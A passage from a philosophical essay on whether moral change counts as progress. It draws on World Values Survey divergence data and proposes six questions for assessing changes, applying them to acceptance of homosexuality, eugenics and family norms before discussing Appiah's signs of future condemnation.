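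The comparison with physics is of limited help, because people also agree about where the nearest river is, and this doesn't make us doubt that there is a river. Whether a realist should expect disagreement depends on how hard moral truths are to see. Huemer thinks many of them are hard to see, so he should be more troubled by universal agreement than a realist who thinks anyone can see that cruelty is wrong.

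Curry's findings also leave out a large part of morality. A slaveholder and an abolitionist can both believe in returning favours and respecting property, yet disagree about whether a human being can be property and who is owed fair treatment. Many slaveholders had false beliefs about the people they enslaved, as Sauer could point out, but ancient slaveholders often knew that their slaves were much like themselves and had simply lost a war. If they were wrong, they were wrong about what they were entitled to do to such people, and moral views on that question have changed.

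### Forty years of surveys

Researchers can measure whether moral views have converged since the 1980s. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) analysed the answers of 406,185 people in 76 countries to the World Values Survey between 1981 and 2022. They used the 40 questions that appeared in all seven rounds. For each question in each round, they calculated every country's average answer on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how widely these averages were spread. The spread grew for 27 of the 40 questions, whereas it should have shrunk if values were converging.

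Countries moved apart most on whether homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion are ever justifiable, and on whether children should learn obedience. The spread between countries grew by 141 per cent for homosexuality, 94 per cent for prostitution, 61 per cent for euthanasia and 42 per cent for obedience. The gap between rich Western countries and the rest of the world widened most on values that favour individual freedom over obedience to the group, which the political scientist Welzel calls "emancipative".

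| Question | Country | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience is an important quality in a child | Australia | 39% | 18% |
| | Pakistan | 32% | 49% |
| Homosexuality is justifiable (0 to 1) | Canada | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| | Hong Kong | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Responsibility is an important quality in a child | Canada | 53% | 47% |
| | Hong Kong | 19% | 52% |

Australia and Pakistan moved in opposite directions on obedience. Canada and Hong Kong both became more accepting of homosexuality, but Canada did so faster, so the gap between them grew from 0.20 to 0.30. Their gap on responsibility in children shrank from 34 percentage points to 5.

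Neighbouring countries also became more alike. The association between proximity and similar values rose from 0.16 in the first round to 0.35 in the last. Countries with similar wealth had similar values throughout, and countries with similar religions tended to as well. But wealth did not have the same effect everywhere. Richer European countries had more distinctive values than poorer ones, while Jackson and Medvedev found no such clear pattern in Asia or Africa. Canada and Hong Kong both went from about $25,000 per person in 2000 to about $50,000 in 2020, but their views on homosexuality moved apart. This is hard to explain on Hanson's theory as well as Huemer's, since equal growth in wealth should have had similar effects.

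Welzel's own results look more favourable to Huemer. According to *Cultures and Persons*, he found that emancipative values rose in almost all the countries he studied, fastest in knowledge economies and slowest in traditional ones. Across 49 countries, larger increases in wealth went with larger shifts towards these values. Welzel concludes that each promotes the other, though a third factor that increased both would produce the same pattern. He had to estimate some of the earlier figures from later trends. Jackson and Medvedev, who looked at the seven most divergent questions separately, found hardly any movement in the averages for Asia and Africa.

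None of those seven questions is among Huemer's nine issues. Countries could be moving toward agreement about slavery and torture while they move apart on divorce. Forty years is also a short period for testing a theory about change over centuries. But Huemer treats growing tolerance in sexual matters as part of the same liberal trend, and that growth has been much less universal than his argument requires.

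### What the surveys mean for the random walk

Schwitzgebel's test was whether independent cultures settle at the same values. A growing spread seems to suggest that they don't. If each country's values changed at random, the spread would also grow, but more and more slowly. Jackson and Medvedev found this slowing. Most of the increase came in the first five rounds, and in 33 countries with data for all three decades, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s but had moved no further apart by the 2010s.

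Yet a random walk doesn't explain why Europe, Oceania and the Americas all moved in the same direction on the most divergent questions, or why neighbours became more alike. Imitation would explain both, but then the countries didn't change independently of one another.

The spread can also grow for a while among countries that are moving toward the same endpoint. Suppose three countries start at 0.2 on some value. Each decade, the first covers 30 per cent of its remaining distance to 1, the second covers 10 per cent of its remaining distance to 1, and the third covers 25 per cent of its remaining distance to 0.6.

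| Decades | Heading quickly for 1 | Heading slowly for 1 | Heading for 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

After four decades, about as long as the World Values Survey has been running, the second and third societies look almost the same and are both far behind the first, though only the second will eventually catch up. So we can't tell from the surveys whether there is one magnetic value, as a realist might hope, or several regional ones. They show no visible global convergence on liberal sexual morality in this period, so anyone who cites such convergence as evidence for realism is relying on a prediction.

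### Questions that don't depend on realism

We can find out a great deal about a moral change without knowing whether there are moral facts. Historians can ask who changed their minds and whether they did so before or after the law changed. Biologists can ask whether crabs suffer. We can check whether people now treat like cases alike, whether they heard both sides, and whether they would keep their new view if they knew how they had come to hold it. We can also ask whose lives got better or worse. A realist and an anti-realist can agree on the answers to all these questions, though they may disagree about why the answers matter.

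They can often agree on the verdict too. Suppose the cook stops boiling crabs alive because she learns that they probably suffer. A realist can say that her view is now closer to the truth. A relativist can say that she is applying her culture's rule against cruelty more accurately. Blackburn can approve of her new attitude and of how she came to it, and Kitcher can say that she now responds to a need she had been ignoring.

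The cook who knows just as much but gives crabs' suffering very little weight is a harder case. If his views are consistent and his culture doesn't object, a relativist can't say he is mistaken. Blackburn can, but in doing so he expresses his own concern for crabs. Kitcher can too, if the problems of crabs count as problems. Only the realist can say that a fact makes the cook wrong regardless of how anyone feels about crabs, and she may be unable to prove it to him.

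## Assessing particular changes

Most of what realists and anti-realists can both check about a moral change comes down to six questions:

1. Are the factual premises of the new view true?
2. If people who held the old view had known the facts, would they have accepted the new one by their own principles?
3. Do people keep the new view when they learn what caused them to adopt it?
4. Would they have reached it if they had heard the arguments in another order, or from somebody else?
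5. Did separate groups reach it independently?
6. Do interest, fashion or power explain the change as well as good reasons do?

Britain's change of mind about boiling crabs does well on the first two questions, because new evidence showed that a rule people already accepted applied to crabs. But simply adding up the answers would be a mistake. Acceptance by old principles means little if the premises are false, since decent people with false beliefs can accept terrible things. The questions about independence and power overlap when one country has imposed its view on others. And a reformer who rejects a basic principle may fail the second question and still be right.

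Buchanan argues in *The Perpetual Struggle* that people who build hierarchies and people who resist them both use morality as a strategic resource. But a moral change isn't mistaken just because it serves the interests of those who seek it. Slaves, for example, had an obvious interest in abolition. It is more useful to ask why people with nothing to gain from abolition came to agree with them.

Here are rough answers for three changes.

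| Question | Acceptance of homosexual relations | Eugenics | Looser family and sexual norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| True premises? | Mostly | No | Disputed, especially about children |
| Acceptable by old principles? | Yes for people who objected to harm, no for many who relied on scripture | Often, given the false premises | Depends on the norm |
| Survives learning its causes? | Often | Probably not | Depends on the norm |
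| Survives another order or persuader? | Untested, but party loyalty seems to matter | Doubtful | Untested |
| Reached independently? | Only in part | No | Only in part |
| Interest, fashion or power explain it as well? | Interest doesn't, fashion may explain some of it | Largely | In part |

### Homosexual relations

American opinion on homosexuality changed little between 1973 and 1990, then shifted quickly. The General Social Survey (*homosex*) has asked about sex between two adults of the same sex since 1973. Among people who gave an opinion, the share who said it was always wrong was 73 per cent in 1973, 76 per cent in 1990, 46 per cent in 2012 and 29 per cent in 2022 (unweighted). The polling company Gallup (2026) asks whether gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable. The share of Americans who said yes rose from 40 per cent in 2001 to 71 per cent in 2022, then fell to 62 per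 cent by May 2026. Gallup changed its wording several times before 2009, so the early part of the rise is less certain than the rest.

Beliefs about the origin of homosexuality changed too. According to Gallup (2018), the share of Americans who think people are born gay rose from 13 per cent in 1977 to 50 per cent in 2018. In 2018, 88 per cent of those who held this belief supported same-sex marriage, compared with 38 per cent of those who attributed homosexuality to upbringing. Gallup says it is unclear whether the belief causes the support.

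Between 1996 and 2018, the share who thought people are born gay rose by 19 points, from 31 to 50 per cent, while support for same-sex marriage rose from 27 to 67 per cent. If the belief caused the whole 50-point gap between the two groups, its spread would account for roughly 0.19 × 50 = 9.5 points of that 40-point rise, or about a quarter. The belief also hardly spread between 2001 and 2012, while moral acceptance rose from 40 to 54 per cent.

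The belief that homosexuality is inborn is also a poor basis for judging it morally. An inborn tendency to violence wouldn't make violence acceptable, and people can choose their religion without doing anything wrong. It matters more whether homosexuality is an illness and whether it harms anyone. In 1957 the psychologist Evelyn Hooker reported that experts could not tell gay men from other men by their results on personality tests, and in 1973 the American Psychiatric Association stopped classifying homosexuality as a disorder. The public took little notice for almost twenty years. Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, add that same-sex marriage hasn't damaged the institution of marriage, though conservatives predicted it would.

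People who condemned homosexuality because they thought it harmful could have accepted it by their own principles once they learned that it wasn't, but people who condemned it because they believed God forbids it had no such reason to change. Pew Research Center's *Americans Especially Likely to View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (2026) reports that 59 per cent of American Protestants and 34 per cent of Catholics still call it morally wrong. Many of them presumably know that psychiatrists don't consider it an illness.

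A man who changed his mind about homosexuality when his daughter came out has learned something about gay people, so he can find out why he changed and still keep his new view. Someone who changed only to fit in with colleagues is in Betty's position. The old view also has a doubtful history. Buchanan and Powell mention the suggestion that prohibiting homosexual acts helped small, vulnerable societies such as the biblical Israelites by keeping birth rates high. If the feeling that these acts are wrong came from that, it is weak evidence that they are wrong today, though this doesn't establish that they are permissible.

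The recent fall in acceptance of gay relationships suggests that people's views depend partly on who is persuading them. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that acceptance among Republicans has dropped 21 points since 2022, to 35 per cent, while among Democrats it has stayed at about 81 per cent. Over the same period, conservative leaders campaigned against diversity programmes. New evidence about gay relationships is unlikely to have reached only Republicans in those four years. Some Republicans may have been following their party, and if so, some Democrats may be following theirs. But party membership also changes, and if tolerant people left the Republican Party, its figure would fall even if nobody changed their mind.

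Acceptance of homosexuality is far from universal. In Pew's 2025 surveys of 25 countries, 5 per cent of Swedes and Germans called it morally unacceptable, compared with 93 per cent of Indonesians and 96 per cent of Nigerians. Disapproval has fallen in several countries since 2013, including South Africa, where MambaOnline's *Almost Half of South Africans Believe Homosexuality Is Morally Wrong* (2026) reports a fall from 62 to 49 per cent. In Slate Star Codex's *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015), a dialogue, the speaker who defends moral progress stops claiming that different civilisations reached the same values independently and relies instead on the agreement of many Western countries. But Western countries influence one another too much for their agreement to count as independent evidence. Condemnation of homosexuality isn't independent either, since Britain wrote laws against homosexual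 acts into the criminal codes of many colonies, including India and Nigeria.

Self-interest explains little, because most of those who changed their minds were not gay. Fashion would explain the speed of the change, but so would the tendency Strimling and colleagues found for opinion to move towards positions with better arguments about harm and fairness. There is a strong case that the old view lost its factual support, but a much weaker one that most people who dropped it did so for that reason.

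### Eugenics

Eugenicists wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, and about thirty American states followed. Together they sterilised more than 60,000 people. Nazi Germany sterilised roughly 400,000. Many supporters were scientists, doctors and social reformers who thought they were bringing morality up to date with biology. Buchanan and Powell write that eugenic propaganda persuaded people to see as a duty what they would otherwise have rejected as immoral, because they believed "defective germplasm" threatened the human gene pool and even civilisation.

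Given that belief, many people could accept sterilisation on principles they already held. When the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck in 1927, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes argued that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes. This consistency reasoning went wrong because Holmes overlooked relevant differences. Vaccination protects the person who receives it and takes away nothing comparable to the ability to have children.

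The facts were open to challenge at the time. Many eugenicists claimed that a single recessive gene caused "feeble-mindedness", so that only people with two copies had the condition. Suppose they were right (they weren't), that 1 per cent of people have it, and that the state sterilises every one of them before they have children. Let q be the gene's share of all copies at its place in the population's DNA. If people pair at random, q² is the share who have the condition, so q starts at 0.1. After n generations,

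q = 0.1 / (1 + 0.1n).

Sterilising everyone with a recessive condition for one generation would reduce its frequency from 1 per cent of people to 0.83 per cent. Reducing it to 0.1 per cent would take 22 generations, or more than 500 years, because most copies of the gene are in healthy carriers, who would not be sterilised. The geneticist Reginald Punnett published a calculation of this kind in 1917. Ronald Fisher, a geneticist who favoured eugenics, replied in 1924 that the first generation's reduction was worth having. The calculation showed that sterilisation would work slowly, but people still had to weigh a small reduction against the liberty of those sterilised.

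The evidence for the gene was also bad. The psychologist Henry Goddard's *The Kallikak Family* (1912), one of the movement's most influential books, relied on a fieldworker who diagnosed dead people from what others remembered about them.

Judges and voters seldom heard from the people they proposed to sterilise. Carrie Buck's lawyer had been a director of the institution that wanted to sterilise her, and he called no witnesses. A social worker testified that Buck's baby daughter, who later made her school's honour roll, had a look that was "not quite normal".

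Buchanan and Powell argue that inequality regularly distorts moral judgment in this way. People who benefit from an unjust arrangement misjudge its victims, and victims who get no schooling have little chance to prove them wrong. One of their examples is a letter, quoted by Tocqueville, from an aristocratic Frenchwoman to her daughter. She writes as a loving grandmother, then mentions in passing that the authorities have broken the leader of a local tax protest on the wheel and hanged others. She approves of the example this sets.

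Agreement between countries would have been misleading as evidence for eugenics. Canada, Germany, Japan and the Scandinavian countries all passed sterilisation laws, but their eugenicists read the same books and went to the same congresses, and the German law resembled a model law by the American Harry Laughlin.

A citizen in 1927 could have noticed that the evidence was weak, that the courts had barely heard the other side, and that the people making the rules would never have to undergo the operation. Noticing this did not require later science, though it did require doubting many experts, which is often a mistake. Some of the firmest opponents were Catholics, whose objections rested on a view of procreation that most secular critics of eugenics today would reject. People can therefore be right about a change for reasons that others find unconvincing.

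### Family and sexual norms

In 2026, 74 per cent of Americans called divorce morally acceptable and 65 per cent said the same of sex between unmarried people, according to Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*. The figure for having a baby outside marriage was 58 per cent, significantly lower than the year before. Pew found that between 2013 and 2025 the share of people calling divorce wrong fell from 59 to 30 per cent in Kenya but rose from 53 to 65 per cent in India.

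Buchanan and Powell count many such changes as progress. They call it "proper de-moralization" when people rightly stop regarding some behaviour as wrong. The old norm was a "surplus moral constraint" that limited people's freedom for no good reason, and guilt could limit it even when nobody enforced the norm. Their examples include lending at interest, interracial marriage, masturbation and premarital sex.

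If these norms did so much harm, we need to explain why people kept them. Buchanan and Powell suggest several reasons. Some norms mark who belongs to a group, as food taboos may do. Others suited earlier conditions and outlasted them. Some serve an elite at everyone else's expense, and some spread because people copy whatever is common or prestigious. A norm can even survive when it benefits nobody. If one Chinese family had stopped binding its daughter's feet while others continued, she would have been hard to marry off. Families therefore had to stop together, and some formed societies whose members pledged to do so.

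These explanations undermine the argument that a norm must be useful because it is old, though they don't show that any particular norm is useless. Buchanan and Powell suspect a norm when it is burdensome, nobody can justify it by appeal to people's freedom or welfare, and there is a good explanation of why it would survive anyway. But they acknowledge that people may fail to see what a norm does.

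Buchanan and Powell give the example of the norm against unmarried women having children. The norm causes suffering, but in an unjust society that gives poor single mothers little support, they think it might be better for women overall in the long run, so dropping it might not be progress. A critic could answer that such a society should support the mothers, and that stigma hurts children who have done nothing wrong. Buchanan and Powell could agree and still say that dropping the norm before that support exists might do harm.

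Conservatives generalise this worry by comparing society to a seamless web, in which cutting one thread may unravel the rest. Hanson's fear of cultural drift is similar. Buchanan and Powell reply that cultures could never have adapted to anything if changing one part always wrecked the others, so the parts must be fairly separable. This is a good reply to the claim that everything depends on everything, but it doesn't show that marriage norms are among the separable parts, because a society with many separable parts can still have some that the rest depend on.

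Buchanan and Powell recommend contained experiments, in which a few places drop a norm first and others watch. American divorce law came close to this when states began, in different years, to let one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent. The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers reported in 2006 that in states that made this change, suicide among women fell by 8 to 16 per cent and domestic violence by about 30 per cent. But in 2004 Jonathan Gruber had found that people who grew up under such laws had less education and lower family incomes as adults. If both findings are right, some people gained and others lost, and someone has to decide how to weigh the gains against the losses. Buchanan and Powell admit that no current theory of justice may be able to settle such questions. Contained experiments may also miss slow effects, such as what happens when a whole generation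 expects marriages to end.

These norms may well deserve different verdicts. Parents who opposed premarital sex mainly because it led to unwanted pregnancies had much less reason to oppose it once reliable contraception arrived, so they could accept the new view without changing their principles. Parents who thought sex belonged only in marriage could not accept it without giving up that principle. The verdict on unmarried parenthood depends largely on how the children do and why, which researchers still dispute.

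### Appiah's signs

The philosopher Appiah, in *What Will Future Generations Condemn Us For?*, suggests three signs that later generations will condemn a current practice. First, people have already heard the arguments against it. Second, its defenders appeal to tradition, human nature or necessity instead of offering moral counterarguments. Third, its supporters avoid facts that would trouble them, as people who ate sugar avoided thinking about the slaves who grew it. GOOD's *What's the Present-Day Equivalent of Slavery?* lists his four candidates: prisons, industrial meat production, the isolation of old people in institutions, and the treatment of the environment.

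Appiah admits that it can be hard to tell a movement like abolition from one like Prohibition while it is happening. We can see how hard by roughly scoring four American practices against his signs.

| Practice | Were the arguments against it familiar? | Did defenders avoid moral arguments? | Did supporters avoid the facts? | Do people widely condemn it now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slavery, 1850 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
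| Drinking alcohol, 1910 | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Compulsory sterilisation, 1927 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Laws against homosexual acts, 1950 | Hardly | No | In part | Yes |

Drinking fits the signs best, since campaigners had spent decades describing drunken husbands and hungry children to people who preferred not to listen. Yet Pew found that only 16 per cent of Americans now call drinking morally wrong. Slavery fits less well than Appiah implies, because many of its defenders did offer moral arguments. In 1837 Senator John C. Calhoun called it "a positive good". We can't tell from four cases picked to be difficult how often the signs fail, but Appiah arrived at the signs by looking back at practices that people now condemn. To test them, he would also need a list of practices that had critics and survived.

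Readers can also apply the signs to whatever they already oppose. Crisis Magazine's *What's Headed to History's Dustbin*, a Catholic reply, finds that abortion fits them. Oxfam's *What will future generations condemn us for?* points out that needless suffering is not one of the signs, although most of Appiah's candidates for future condemnation involve it.

The signs are more useful for judging reasons than for predicting the future. If the defenders of a practice have no moral argument for it and won't look at its effects, their case is weak today, whatever later generations think.

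### Choosing the cases

Starting from examples such as the abolition of slavery or gay rights seems to decide in advance what counts as progress. According to Sauer and colleagues, critics object that theories built on agreed examples take the status quo for granted and may reinforce Eurocentric ideas. Buchanan and Powell are open to this objection because they explicitly assume a broadly liberal point of view.

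One answer is to define progress before choosing examples. In *Moral progress – criteria and examples*, Christoph Lumer (2025) defines it by treating well-being as the only thing with intrinsic moral value. He argues for this from what is rational for a person to want, without relying on moral premises. His approach avoids choosing examples by personal preference, but someone who thinks that murderers deserve to suffer will reject his standard from the start. Buchanan and Powell instead offer a list of kinds of progress that they call provisional.

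We could also use a list that somebody else chose, such as the 20 behaviours in Gallup's annual survey, and ask the same six questions about every item. This would at least prevent us from examining only the changes we like, since the list includes some that few readers would think of as progress. For example, Gallup found that acceptance of polygamy rose from 7 per cent in 2001 to 21 per cent in 2025.

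The questions assume some values, such as caring about truth and hearing both sides. But people with very different moral views accept these values, at least when they judge other people's changes of mind, and the answers can go against the person asking. In the Slate Star Codex dialogue, one speaker suggests that an observer in 1750 might have looked at three centuries of European expansion and concluded that history was moving towards colonisation. He would have picked colonisation as his example of progress, but he would have had reason to doubt it if he had asked whether the colonised peoples had been heard, and whether profit and power explained Europe's enthusiasm just as well.
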